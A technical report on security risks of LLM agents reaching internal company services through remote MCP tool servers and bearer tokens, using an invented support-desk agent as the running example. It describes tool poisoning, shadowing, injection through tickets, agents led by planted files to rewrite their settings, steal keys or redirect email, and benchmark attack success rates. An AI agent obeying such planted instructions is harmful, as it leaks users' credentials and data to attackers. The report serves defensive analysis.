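# Security risks of connecting LLM agents to internal company services through remote tool servers and bearer tokens

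## How an agent reaches internal services through a remote tool server

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is an operation that other software offers to the agent, such as looking up a customer or closing a support ticket. Companies now give agents tools that reach their internal services, mostly over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP, which the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, is an open standard for discovering and calling outside tools.

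A tool server is the software that offers tools to an agent. Some tool servers run on the user's own machine. A remote tool server runs elsewhere on the network and typically carries out calls from many agents at once. It therefore has to distinguish permitted callers from everyone else, usually by requiring a bearer token. A bearer token is a credential that gives access to whoever presents it, with no further proof of identity.

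The running example is an invented company whose support staff use an agent connected to three internal tool servers. The customer-records server lists 12 tools, the ticketing server 13 and the code-repository server 15. The agent's usual task requires 4 of these 40 tools, which it uses to read a ticket, look up the customer, search the repository's list of known bugs and post a reply. The other 36 include tools that export customer lists, delete tickets and change code.

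### Connecting and getting a token

A support worker asks the agent to answer a ticket in which a customer reports a double charge. The worker types into the host, the application that runs the model. The host contains three clients, each of which talks to one tool server. According to the Model Context Protocol project's architecture guide, the host creates a separate client for each server. The project also describes the host as controlling which connections are allowed and enforcing security policy and consent.

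If the client for customer records has no token yet, the server refuses its first request and points it to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens after checking identity and consent. The client then uses OAuth, a standard that allows a user or company to let a program act on an account without handing over the password. In the flow that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies, the client opens a browser window, the worker approves the access there, and the authorization server sends back a code that the client exchanges for an access token, which is a bearer token.

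The token's scope sets which kinds of action it permits, such as reading customer records but not changing them. Its audience is the one service that should accept it, in this case the customer-records server rather than the ticketing server.

Many connections skip some of these steps. With the enterprise option in Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), an administrator authorizes a connection once for the whole organization, and each employee inherits it at first login through existing group memberships. The support worker may then never see a consent screen, because the administrator has already decided what the agent can reach for everyone in the group. Other clients skip OAuth and present an API key that a person created by hand. In one snapshot of PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*, which shows live traffic to the analytics company's own tool server, 83.9% of agent sign-ins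 used OAuth and 16.1% used personal API keys. This is weak evidence about internal servers, since it covers one vendor's server with outside customers, but it shows that both methods are in everyday use. A server can also require no credential, because authorization remains optional in the specification.

### From the tool list to the model

Next the client asks the server which tools it has. The reply is a list of tool descriptions. A tool description consists of a name, an explanatory text and a list of parameters, and the model reads it to decide when and how to call the tool. For the invented customer lookup it might look like this:

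```json
{
  "name": "get_customer",
  "description": "Look up one customer's record by customer number",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": { "customer_id": { "type": "string" } },
    "required": ["customer_id"]
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, or to list every tool and refuse forbidden calls later. In the second case, an agent with a read-only token may still see the export and delete tools. The list can also change over time. Each reply specifies how long the client may reuse it (five minutes in the specification's example), and a server that supports change notices should send them to subscribed clients.

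The host then combines the tool lists from all three servers. The sample code in the Model Context Protocol architecture guide loops over every connected server and registers every tool it finds with the conversation, without choosing among them. In the example company, all 40 tool descriptions go into the model's context, the text the model works from, alongside the worker's request.

The first security problem on this path comes from tool descriptions, not tokens. Whoever runs a tool server writes its descriptions, and the model reads them in the same context as the worker's instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which someone places text where a model will read it so that the model follows it as an instruction. Prompt injection in a tool description is called tool poisoning.

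### The call

The model now picks a tool by outputting its name and a set of arguments. The host intercepts that output, identifies which server offers the tool, and passes the call to the right client. The model itself never connects to the network. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP's security and safety risks, treats this mediation as the protocol's main security boundary because the host can stop a call before sending it.

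Whether anything stops a tool call depends on the host. The Model Context Protocol's rules on tools recommend that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host show the arguments before sending them, but a host can conform without following either recommendation. Gaire and colleagues describe human approval as the primary and often the only defense against agents' harmful actions. That is not very reassuring if a worker has to approve dozens of calls a day.

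If the call goes ahead, the client sends something like the following (without some required metadata):

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: customers.internal.example
Authorization: Bearer ACCESS_TOKEN
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: get_customer

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_customer",
            "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-2093"}}}
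```

The "Authorization" line carries the token, and the client has to include it in every request. The token shows that the sender holds a valid credential for this server, but it contains no information about why the model chose this call. The server receives the same valid token and well-formed request whether the lookup was prompted by the worker's question or by a sentence that a stranger planted in a ticket.

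Gaire and colleagues write that MCP relies on process-based access control, whereas web services authenticate callers through headers. Their description fits local servers, which run as processes on the user's machine and take their credentials from the environment. The remote servers in this report instead authenticate callers through a header that carries the bearer token.

### Inside the server, and back to the model

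The customer-records server first checks the token. It must confirm that the token has not expired and that its audience is this server. It should refuse a token whose scope is too narrow for the call, and it can list the missing scopes when it does. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the client may then request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the missing ones, so an agent's access can grow as it works.

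The server then has to act on the actual customer database, which has its own access rules. The server commonly logs in with its own account, which can often read far more than any single support worker is allowed to. It can then become a confused deputy, a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority gets to use it for them. For example, a worker may be allowed to see customers in only one region, while the server's database account can see all of them. Unless the server checks whom it is acting for, anyone who can steer the agent can read the whole table, even though every token used along the way is valid. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that a typical deployment involves more than two parties. It can include a user, a host, several clients and servers, and the services behind them, sometimes across company boundaries, and each link needs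 its own rules for who may do what.

Finally, the server returns a result, which the host adds to the conversation for the model to read. Errors usually go back to the model too, so it can correct its arguments and try again. The model then decides what to do next, and the cycle repeats. A single request from a worker often requires several calls. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) gives the example of a user asking for help preparing a meeting, which may require calls to a calendar, a chat service, an email account and a document store.

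The results a tool returns are the second route for prompt injection. For a support agent, this route is open to more people than the tool descriptions are, because anyone who can write to the support desk can put text in a ticket, while the descriptions come from whoever runs the server. Even a patched, correctly configured ticketing server with an honest operator can pass hostile text to the model, because it is meant to return what tickets contain.

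Results can also carry identifiers that the model must return in later calls, such as the number of a half-finished reply. The protocol keeps no session between calls, so servers use these identifiers to connect one call with the next. Under the Model Context Protocol guidance, a server with authentication should check the caller's rights against the identifier on every call. On a server without authentication, the identifier is itself a bearer token, and under the same guidance it should be hard to guess and short-lived.

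### Four sources of harm

Harm can enter this path from four sides.

An outsider may reach the server directly if it checks no credentials, or steal a token and present it. In the example, someone who finds the agent's customer-records token in a log file can query the records from any machine that can reach the server, without using the agent or the model.

A tool server may be malicious from the start or become so after a company connects to it. Gaire and colleagues list developers who publish deceptive servers, developers who alter a tool's definition after installation, and supply-chain attackers who slip changes into updates. Such a server controls the tool descriptions and results the model reads, and receives the arguments the model sends. The example company's three servers are internal, which makes an openly malicious operator less likely, but a compromised dependency or hijacked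 update would do the same damage.

An attacker can plant instructions in data the agent will read and have the agent carry them out with its own valid credentials, without needing a stolen token or a malicious server. The damage depends on which other tools the agent can use. A hostile ticket is a nuisance if the agent can only read tickets and post replies, but a serious threat if the agent can also export customer lists or change code.

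An agent can also make mistakes or overreach without an attacker being involved. A model can pick the wrong one of the 40 tools, fill in the wrong customer number, or take a vague request as permission to do something drastic. Gaire and colleagues distinguish security failures, which involve an adversary, from safety failures, in which the system follows valid instructions but produces a bad result. They also argue that the two overlap in MCP. In their example, an attacker plants a document in a company's knowledge base, and the model mistakenly concludes from it that it has permission to delete a database.

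The distinction is still useful because the defenses differ. Checking tokens keeps out outsiders who have none, but it doesn't protect against hostile text in a ticket or an agent that deletes the wrong record, because in both cases the token is genuine and the rightful client sent it. Narrower access is the only measure that helps with all four, though it limits the damage rather than preventing the event. It also limits what employees can do if they deliberately misuse an agent's access, which Gaire and colleagues count as a separate threat.

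### How the specification developed

Much of what the path above relies on was added after the protocol's release. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers built the protocol over a few months in 2024, and Anthropic released it on 25 November. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) presented it as a way to connect AI assistants to content repositories, business tools and development environments, so it was intended from the start for systems that hold confidential material. Yet Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) left authentication and authorization out of the core specification, though clients and servers could agree on their own schemes.

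The 26 March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 and the type of HTTP connection that remote servers now use (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It also introduced labels that a server can use to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Because the server writes these labels itself, clients must treat them as untrusted unless they trust the server.

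The next revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025), released on 18 June 2025, classified tool servers as OAuth resource servers, which accept and check tokens that a separate authorization server issues. A company can therefore issue tokens through a sign-in system it already runs. The revision also required clients to name the server for which they want a token, to guard against malicious servers that try to obtain tokens.

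The revision of 25 November 2025 addressed how an authorization server identifies clients. Parecki (2025), who contributed to the specification, explains that in traditional OAuth a developer registers an application on a portal and receives an identifier and a secret, which works well when there is one central service. MCP, however, has any number of clients and servers. The earlier workaround let clients register themselves, but it required the authorization server to offer a public interface for registration, as Techzine's *Model Context Protocol receives major update on its first anniversary* notes. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project now recommended using a web address as the client's identifier, from which the authorization server fetches a description of the client. The following revision formally deprecated self-registration in favor of this method (Model Context Protocol, *Key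 Changes*).

The next revision, dated 28 July 2026, is the current one, and it made the protocol stateless. Previously, a client opened a session with a handshake and received a session number that tied it to one copy of the server. A comparison from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project shows that a tool call that used to take two requests and a session number now takes one self-contained request, which any copy of the server can handle. The maintainers made the change mainly to increase capacity, but it also helps defenders. The tool's name now travels in a header, as in the example call, so a gateway (a service between agents and tool servers that checks, records or blocks calls) can decide whether to allow a call without parsing its contents. Servers reject requests whose header and contents don't match. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement also lists tighter OAuth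 checks, including a requirement that clients validate the authorization server's identity when the response includes it.

The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the handshake and the session, so earlier descriptions, including the survey by Gaire and colleagues, still show them. Software written for an earlier version keeps using both until someone upgrades it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap schedules the next revision for 30 March 2027, replacing an earlier target of December 2026.

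### How widely companies use it

The maintainers publish download counts for their software development kits, the libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) report more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Total downloads since launch have passed 5 billion, including over 4.5 billion in the past year.

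Downloads overstate the number of deployments because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but usage figures also suggest growth. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has hosted the protocol since December 2025, reports that tool calls from ChatGPT users had reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, more than doubling in August alone. The foundation doesn't give the underlying counts, and some of the rise reflects a product launch, since OpenAI was expanding ChatGPT's support for MCP over the same period.

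The number of servers is less certain. Anthropic listed over 950 in Claude's public directory in July 2026, while *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 10,000 connectors available for Claude in November. The two figures probably count different things. A public directory would also omit a server that a company builds for its own customer records and keeps on its own network. Vendors are making such servers easier to connect. Anthropic offers, as a research preview, tunnels that link Claude to tool servers inside a private network without a public address or new firewall openings for incoming traffic.

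## What automatic registration of every tool adds to the agent's reach

Automatic registration makes every tool that a connected server lists available to the agent. The example company's agent needs 4 tools but receives 40, because nobody chose among them. Registering tools this way takes a few lines of code, and it determines which actions a malicious ticket or a model error can trigger.

### What the host does with the list

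Besides adding each tool's description to the model's context, the host records which server offers the tool so that it knows where to send a call. A simplified version of that step looks like this:

```python
registry = {}
for server in connected_servers:
    for tool in server.list_tools():
        registry[tool.name] = (server, tool)
```

If the model calls a tool that isn't in the registry, the call fails, even if a hostile ticket prompted it. Leaving a tool out is therefore a stronger control than telling the model not to use it, because other text the model reads can override that instruction.

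An agent can use a registered tool only if the token's scope allows it. But a token can permit much more than the registered tools do. According to the scopes OpenAI publishes, all five tools in its older, ready-made Gmail connection require `gmail.modify`, though they only search and read mail. The token would therefore let the agent change mail if the connection had a tool for doing so. The lack of such a tool offers no protection against a thief, who can present the stolen token to the mail service without going through the host.

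### Reach from tools the task does not need

Google's tool server for Cloud SQL, its hosted database service, includes both tools that read information and tools that change it. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud SQL remote MCP server* lists `list_users`, `create_user`, `restore_backup` and `import_data` among the tools that become available in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. Someone who connects the server to list a database's accounts also gives the agent a tool for creating them.

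Tools that look safe separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI gives the example of a web page containing instructions to look up a customer and put the customer's email address in a URL. When the agent fetches that URL, it discloses the email address to whoever runs the site, even if the customer lookup tool is read-only. Going from 4 tools to 40 raises the number of possible pairs from 6 to 780. Most pairs are harmless, but a reviewer who considers tools one at a time can easily miss the dangerous ones.

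A short tool list doesn't remove this problem. The example agent's four necessary tools include a customer lookup and a way to post replies, so an attacker could still use a ticket to try to get one customer's details into a reply to another. The 36 extra tools could make the damage larger and permanent. Through the same ticket, the attacker could use the export tool to go after the whole customer list and the delete tool to destroy the evidence.

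Extra tools also let an agent do more harm by mistake. According to *MCP connector*, Anthropic's guide to connecting its Claude models to remote tool servers, Claude calls a tool when a request matches the tool's description, even if the user never mentions the tool. For example, if a server for the issue tracker Jira is connected, asking what is blocking a release is enough to trigger a call. The guide says that clear descriptions improve selection, and it suggests showing the model only the relevant tools when there are dozens across several servers. This implies that long lists make the choice harder, but the guide gives no error rates.

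Registering more tools can make the agent's mistakes more harmful even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose the model picks the wrong tool once in 1,000 calls and the support desk's agents make 800 calls a day. That is about four wrong picks in a five-day week. With four registered tools, a wrong pick is usually a pointless search or at worst a premature reply. With 40, it could be a deletion. The damage would be greater if the model tended to choose the more powerful of two suitable tools, for example by exporting every customer record to find one customer.

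### Tools with the same name

The simplified code above can send a tool call to the wrong server when an agent connects to more than one. If the ticketing server and the code-repository server both offer a tool called `search`, the second entry overwrites the first. When the model then calls `search` to look up a ticket, the host sends the query, which may include a customer's name, to the code-repository server.

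Generic names make such collisions likely. All eight office connections that OpenAI documents have a tool called `get_profile`, and five have one called `search`. A host can keep one tool from overwriting another by storing the server's name along with the tool's. Anthropic's connector requires a unique name for each server and reports that name with every call, so a developer can at least see in the logs which server each call went to.

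This fixes the routing, but the model may still face two search tools with similar descriptions and pick the wrong one. That is mostly a nuisance when both servers are internal. It is more serious when an outside server offers a tool whose name imitates a trusted one, because if the model picks the imitation, whoever runs that server receives the arguments meant for the trusted tool. A reviewer looking only at the outside server's tool list could find nothing wrong, since the problem arises only when both servers are connected.

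### Tools that arrive later

A server's operator can add tools at any time. If the host registers every tool, a new one becomes available to the agent the next time the host fetches the tool list. If the operator of the example ticketing server added a refund tool, the support agent could then issue refunds even though no one at the support desk had decided that it should.

When a new tool reaches the agent depends on the platform. OpenAI doesn't fetch the list again while the earlier one remains in the conversation's context, so a new tool typically reaches the agent in its next conversation. OpenAI recommends keeping the list in context for speed, which also keeps the set of tools stable during a task. Microsoft's Foundry agent platform has a preview feature called Toolboxes, which bundles many tools behind one address. According to Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol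 servers*, a company can add or reconfigure tools in a Toolbox without changing the agent's code. This suits a central team that reviews tools for everyone, but it also means the developer who tested the agent may not know what it can do a month later.

When a server adds a tool, the agent gets it automatically if the developer has listed only which tools to exclude, but not if the developer has listed which tools to permit. Anthropic's connector accepts both kinds of list, and if a listed name matches no tool on the server, it logs a warning on Anthropic's side but returns no error to the developer. If a developer excludes `delete_ticket` and the server's next release renames it `remove_ticket`, the agent gains a working delete tool. With a list of permitted tools, the agent loses access to a renamed tool instead, which someone will probably notice when the task fails.

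Neither kind of list catches a tool that keeps its name and changes what it does, a problem that the next section covers.

### What the main platforms do by default

All four large platforms compared here can register every tool on a server when the developer doesn't specify any. They differ more on whether a person has to approve tool calls.

The evidence on tool selection in Google's software comes from other software makers. According to FastMCP, a library for building tool servers and clients, Google's development kits for its Gemini models fetch a server's tool list, expose those tools to the model and call them automatically. Google's support was experimental at the time. *Gemini Interactions*, part of the documentation for the agent framework Agno, covers a newer Google interface in which a list of allowed tools is optional.

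| Platform | If the developer names no tools | How to narrow the set | Approval by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Responses API | Imports all | List names in `allowed_tools` | Yes, for every call |
| Anthropic, MCP connector | Enables all | Turn the default off and enable named tools, or disable named tools | No; the connector's tool options include no approval setting |
| Microsoft, Foundry | Admits all if `allowed_tools` is empty | List names in `allowed_tools` | Yes, for every call |
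| Google, Gemini | Exposes all, in the development kits | List names in `allowed_tools`, in the Interactions interface | No; the development kits call tools automatically |

The Anthropic row covers only the connector, through which Anthropic's systems contact the tool server on the developer's behalf. Anthropic's separate service for hosted agents has a permission policy that a developer can set to always allow or always ask. Someone who moves an agent between Anthropic products therefore can't assume that the same checks apply.

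Microsoft's default approval setting appears in its tutorial *Tools and Your First Code (Part 2)*, which warns developers that they will run into approval requests immediately. The setting for tool selection is easy to misread. Sample code in a copy of a Microsoft course hosted by Mintlify, a documentation service, sets `allowed_tools` to an empty list, with a comment explaining that this allows all tools. A developer could reasonably read the line as allowing none. A program that builds the list automatically and ends up with nothing in it, perhaps because of a typing error in a settings file, would give the agent access to every tool on the server.

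Approval defaults are also easy to turn off. OpenAI's introductory example skips approvals. OpenAI explains that the example server offers only public documentation, and advises developers to use approvals when sharing sensitive data. But developers tend to copy example code without the explanation next to it, and one who changes the address in this example to that of a customer-records server gets an agent that can call every tool on it unsupervised.

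The platforms' advice is more cautious than their defaults. Microsoft recommends a list of allowed tools, plus approval for high-risk operations such as writing data. Anthropic recommends disabling write and destructive tools for assistants that only need to read. OpenAI introduces its filter mainly as a way to save money and time, but its safety guidance also recommends using it to require approval for sensitive actions. Some makers of tool servers have started to warn their users. Apache ShardingSphere, an open-source database project, points out that Anthropic's connector enables every tool by default, and it advises users running read-only assistants or controlled trials to disable the write tools they don't need.

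### Who can add a server

Filters limit which tools an agent gets from a connected server, but someone also has to decide which servers to connect. According to Anthropic's *Control MCP server access for your organization*, users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can connect any server by default. Administrators can restrict this with lists of permitted or blocked servers. Anthropic reviews connectors before adding them to its public directory, but it doesn't audit the security of any server.

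An incident from October 2026 shows that the agent itself may be able to change its connections. In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, the security company Forever Security describes an instruction file it found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. Coding agents read and follow such files, which normally contain a project's working guidelines. This one directed the agent to rewrite its own configuration and install malicious software, but the company's product stopped the installation before any code ran. Nobody knew how the file had got there, though a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user clicking or approving anything.

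Forever Security then tested the file on OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, reports that Codex ran the attacker's software in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these runs used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such files only in folders it trusts, and it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, in any project.

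For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, with instructions to change a setting so that requests meant for Anthropic's model went to a server the attacker controlled. Each request carried the user's login token. This worked about 50% of the time. The two percentages aren't a comparison of the products because the attacks were different, though the researchers did find Claude much harder to fool.

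Coding agents commonly keep their tool server connections in settings files. If the agent can edit those files, anyone whose text it reads may be able to make it add a server or remove a filter. Filters and server lists are therefore much more reliable in files that the agent's account can't write to.

Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous, because a vendor could let agents follow a project's guidelines and still require a person's approval before they act on a file's instruction to change settings for every future session. According to Markovic, Claude Code normally does ask before a change like this, but a success rate of about 50% suggests that asking helps less than one would hope.

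The number of exposed companies is less clear. Forever Security writes in one place that half of the companies it measured had employees running coding agents, and in another makes the much stronger claim that about half of its customers run one inside the Downloads folder. Both figures come from its own customers, and it sells protection against this kind of attack.

### Checking a server before connecting it

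A company could also check what a server's tools can do before connecting it. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents mcp-sec-audit, a program that looks for risky capabilities such as writing files, running commands and opening network connections.

The program's code analysis searches a server's source code and tool descriptions for telltale words and patterns. Its run-time analysis starts the server in an isolated container, sends it hostile inputs, and records which files, commands and network connections it uses. The program then adds up its findings into a risk score out of 100 and suggests protections, such as giving the server read-only access to a folder.

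Huang and colleagues tested the pattern search on a single malicious tool made for the trial, then on MCPTox, a collection of poisoned tool descriptions built around 45 real servers. The program flagged 367 of 491 samples, or 74.7%. They also report detecting 100% of samples with explicit signs of a risky capability, but this means little because those signs are the patterns the program searches for. The other 124 samples contained no such signs, and an attacker who knows the patterns can try to avoid them.

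The last test used nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Run-time analysis caught all nine. Code analysis caught only the two written in Python, mostly because it doesn't yet support JavaScript, the language of the other seven.

The program caught nine out of nine vulnerable servers, but the test included no harmless ones, so it can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless servers wrongly flagged. A program that flagged every server would also have scored nine out of nine. The published results are compatible with a false-alarm rate of 5% or 80%. Suppose a company screens 100 servers, of which 5 are dangerous, and the program catches all 5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the company has about 10 servers to investigate, and half of them are real problems. At 80%, it has 81 to investigate and will probably stop looking.

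The scores give some reason to suspect the worse case, because five of the JavaScript servers received exactly 60.7 although their flaws have little in common. Two demonstrated indirect prompt injection, and the other three had malicious tools, a misleading name and outdated packages. The remaining two JavaScript servers scored slightly higher, at 62.3 and 65.3. The most likely explanation is that the run-time analysis mostly measured something these servers share, such as the ordinary activity of starting a JavaScript program in the container. If so, a harmless JavaScript server might also score about 60, and running a few would show whether it does.

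Another, smaller problem is that Huang and colleagues say run-time analysis raised scores by 36.2 points on average, but the nine increases they list average about 52.

Huang and colleagues suggest blocking new server code when the program rates its risk as critical. That threshold would have let through all the poisoned samples, none of which scored above medium, and all nine vulnerable servers, none of which scored above high.

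The program is more convincing as an inventory than as a scoring system. Whatever a server's score, it is useful to know before connecting it that a server described as a document search can also run commands. The inventory can't show whether the agent needs that ability, because that depends on the agent's task rather than the server.

### The case for registering everything

People who build general-purpose agents have good reasons to register every tool. They can't predict what users will ask for, and an assistant that can read a calendar but can't move a meeting will frustrate them. A list of selected tools also has to be updated as servers change. Anthropic's hosted agents can each connect to up to 20 servers, so at 15 tools per server, someone would have to review 300 tools.

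Set-up effort is a weak reason to register every tool when the agent's task is known. The support agent's list would contain four names. For at least one server in Microsoft's catalog, a developer can select a subset of tools on screen instead of listing them in code. Finding out which four tools the agent needs takes more work than typing their names, but a company has to do that work to know what its agent is for.

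Another option is to let the agent find tools as it needs them. Docker's *MCP Catalog Tool* describes an agent that starts with a few tools for searching a curated catalog of servers and switching those servers on or off. Tools from inactive servers stay out of the model's context. OpenAI and Anthropic offer a similar feature that loads an individual tool's description only when the model searches for that tool.

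Letting the agent switch on tools from a catalog as it needs them reduces cost and clutter. It may also reduce honest mistakes, since the model has fewer irrelevant tools in front of it at any moment. It does much less against an attacker, who can write a ticket telling the agent to switch on any tool in the catalog. The protection therefore depends on how carefully someone chose which tools to include.

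The best defense of automatic registration is that, on OpenAI's and Microsoft's default settings, the agent may see all 40 tools but can't use any of them until someone approves. Approval works only while people read the requests, which gets less likely as requests pile up, and it doesn't suit an agent that runs overnight unattended. OpenAI tells developers that they can skip approvals once they trust a server. If an agent has every tool registered, skipping approvals removes the host's last check on all of them, unless the developer limits the exemption to named tools.

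For the support agent, automatic registration saves a few minutes of work but adds 36 ways for things to go wrong. For a general-purpose assistant, the benefits and risks are more evenly matched. A reasonable compromise is to register reading tools automatically from servers the company has reviewed, and to require separate approval for each tool that writes, deletes or runs code. The company would need to sort the tools itself, because a server's own read-only labels are only as trustworthy as the server. It would also need to keep tools that read confidential records apart from tools that can contact the outside world, because a web request can send data out even when neither tool changes anything.

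## Tool descriptions that mislead the model, and tools that change after approval

A list of permitted tools limits which tools an agent can call, but not how their descriptions influence the model, which reads all of them before it calls any. A server's operator can also rewrite a description after the company has approved the tool.

### How a description acts before any call

Nothing in the model's context firmly separates instructions from reference material, and tool descriptions are supposed to influence the model. A sentence such as "use this tool when the customer mentions an invoice" is normal and useful. In tool poisoning, an attacker uses the same influence for their own benefit.

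A tool's description can include instructions about other tools. Suppose the example company adds an outside translation server so that its agent can answer customers abroad. The translation tool's description could include a false rule about the customer lookup or the reply tool. If the model follows that rule, it misuses the company's own tools, even in a conversation that needs no translation. The call to the customer-records server looks normal, and the translation server's logs may show no calls.

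*MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, introduced the term tool poisoning and reported two experiments with Cursor, a coding agent. In one, the description of a tool for adding two numbers led the agent to read the user's private login key and a settings file of the kind that holds credentials for other tool servers. The agent sent both to the malicious server in an extra argument to the addition tool. In the other, the researchers connected Cursor to a malicious server and a trusted server with an email tool. The malicious server's description led the agent to send every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing.

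Later that month, *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, explained why this undermines two of the protocol's protections. Approval of tool calls is supposed to prevent a tool from doing harm before it is called, but a tool's description takes effect as soon as the host loads it. Servers are also supposed to be isolated by their separate connections, but one can influence another through the model, which reads text from the first and then acts through the second. Trail of Bits found that Claude Desktop and the other hosts and models it tested followed a malicious description while using other tools.

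A person who approves each call may not notice either. Cursor asked the user to confirm the addition, but its dialog didn't show the stolen key. In the email experiment, the changed recipient appeared only in the call's arguments. Trail of Bits adds that people often use assistants for work they don't know well, which makes them poor judges of unfamiliar commands.

### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

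Demonstrations show that an attack is possible but not how reliably it works. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured reliability using 45 real tool servers with 353 tools in total. The researchers used language models to help write 1,348 malicious test cases and checked each one by hand. Each case pairs an ordinary user request with one poisoned tool. The researchers put the poisoned tool's description into the model's context alongside those of the server's genuine tools, sent the request, and recorded which tools the model called and with what arguments. They counted an attack as successful if the model used a genuine tool to carry out the malicious action.

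The average attack success rate across 20 model settings was 36.5%, ranging from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed only the arguments of a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked best, at 46.7%. They are hard to notice because the agent calls the tool that the user expects. The rate was 36.7% for attacks in which the user requested the poisoned tool's advertised function and the model was led to use a different tool for something harmful. It was 26.7% for attacks in which the poisoned tool was disguised as a background check and led the model to make a harmful call that nobody had requested.

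Models almost never recognized the attack. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the malicious text. In another 18.9% of failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues count these cases as failures because they are less stealthy, though a company would hardly consider them safe.

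Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their evidence that reasoning makes models more vulnerable is strong. Attacks on four Qwen3 models succeeded about 45% of the time on average with reasoning on and 15% with it off. The evidence on model size is much weaker. Qwen3-14b was less vulnerable than the smaller Qwen3-8b, and the largest Qwen3 model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion-parameter one when both used reasoning. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, was among the most vulnerable, with a 61.8% attack success rate.

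The benchmark has other limits. All its models date from 2025 or earlier, and it tests which tool call a model chooses, without a host or person who might block that call. The published case counts for the three kinds of attack (224, 548 and 725) also add up to 1,497, not the reported total of 1,348.

Tests that plant malicious instructions in the data a tool returns don't show how well a model resists such instructions in tool descriptions. When Wang and colleagues moved instructions from one of these tests into tool descriptions, the attack success rate on Qwen3-8b was at most 0.1%, compared with 41.8% for their own attack cases with reasoning on. So a vendor's good results against hostile documents or tickets don't show that its model resists tool poisoning.

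*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (November 2026) provides newer figures, from tests of 18 models and 12 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents). Tool poisoning succeeded in 1,460 of 5,359 tests, or 27.2%. Including the other attacks the study tested, there were 2,113 successes. In 1,371 of these, the agent executed the attacker's tool, which the researchers confirmed by a marker in the call.

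The two studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the drop from 36.5% to 27.2% doesn't show that models have improved. A determined attacker may also do better than either average. Wang and colleagues note that their attacks weren't tuned to defeat a particular defense, and *Weighing the Envelope* (2026), a study of defenses for single agents, cites earlier work called ToolHijacker, which optimizes the wording of a poisoned description.

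### What the host adds

A host could catch a poisoned description before the model reads it, or stop the resulting call. In November 2025, the research group behind the mcp-sec-audit scanner tested whether seven products do this (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*). Their four poisoned tools aimed to read secret files, log the user's activity, create a deceptive link, and download and run a script. They rated a result partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits.

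| Host | Safe | Partial | Unsafe | Automatic check of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partial |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 | Partial |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 | None |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 | None |

Five of the seven hosts had no automatic check of tool descriptions, yet most attacks on those hosts failed or only partly worked. Much of the protection came from the model. Claude Desktop, for example, did well because its model refused to read secret files or download scripts. That protection can change whenever the company switches models, even if the host's security settings stay the same.

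Some of the safe results also have little to do with security. Gemini CLI and Claude Code passed the deceptive-link test because, according to Huang and colleagues, their text-only interfaces can't produce links with hidden destinations. The approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument of a call, but users had to scroll sideways to see long values in full.

The test by Huang and colleagues can't establish their claim that the choice of host matters more than the choice of model, because the hosts didn't all run the same model. Cursor used several models under its default setting, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Langflow used an older Claude model than Claude Desktop did. Cursor's four failures may therefore partly reflect its models. The script test is also hard to interpret, because Cursor and Cline ran the script when explicitly instructed to, which isn't clearly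 a case of tool poisoning. The tested versions are now a year old, so the results are more useful for understanding where protection comes from than for choosing a host.

### Tools that change after approval

Even a careful review of a tool description covers only the text the server provided that day. A silent change alters what a tool or server does without changing its name or alerting anyone. A hostile silent change is called a rug pull.

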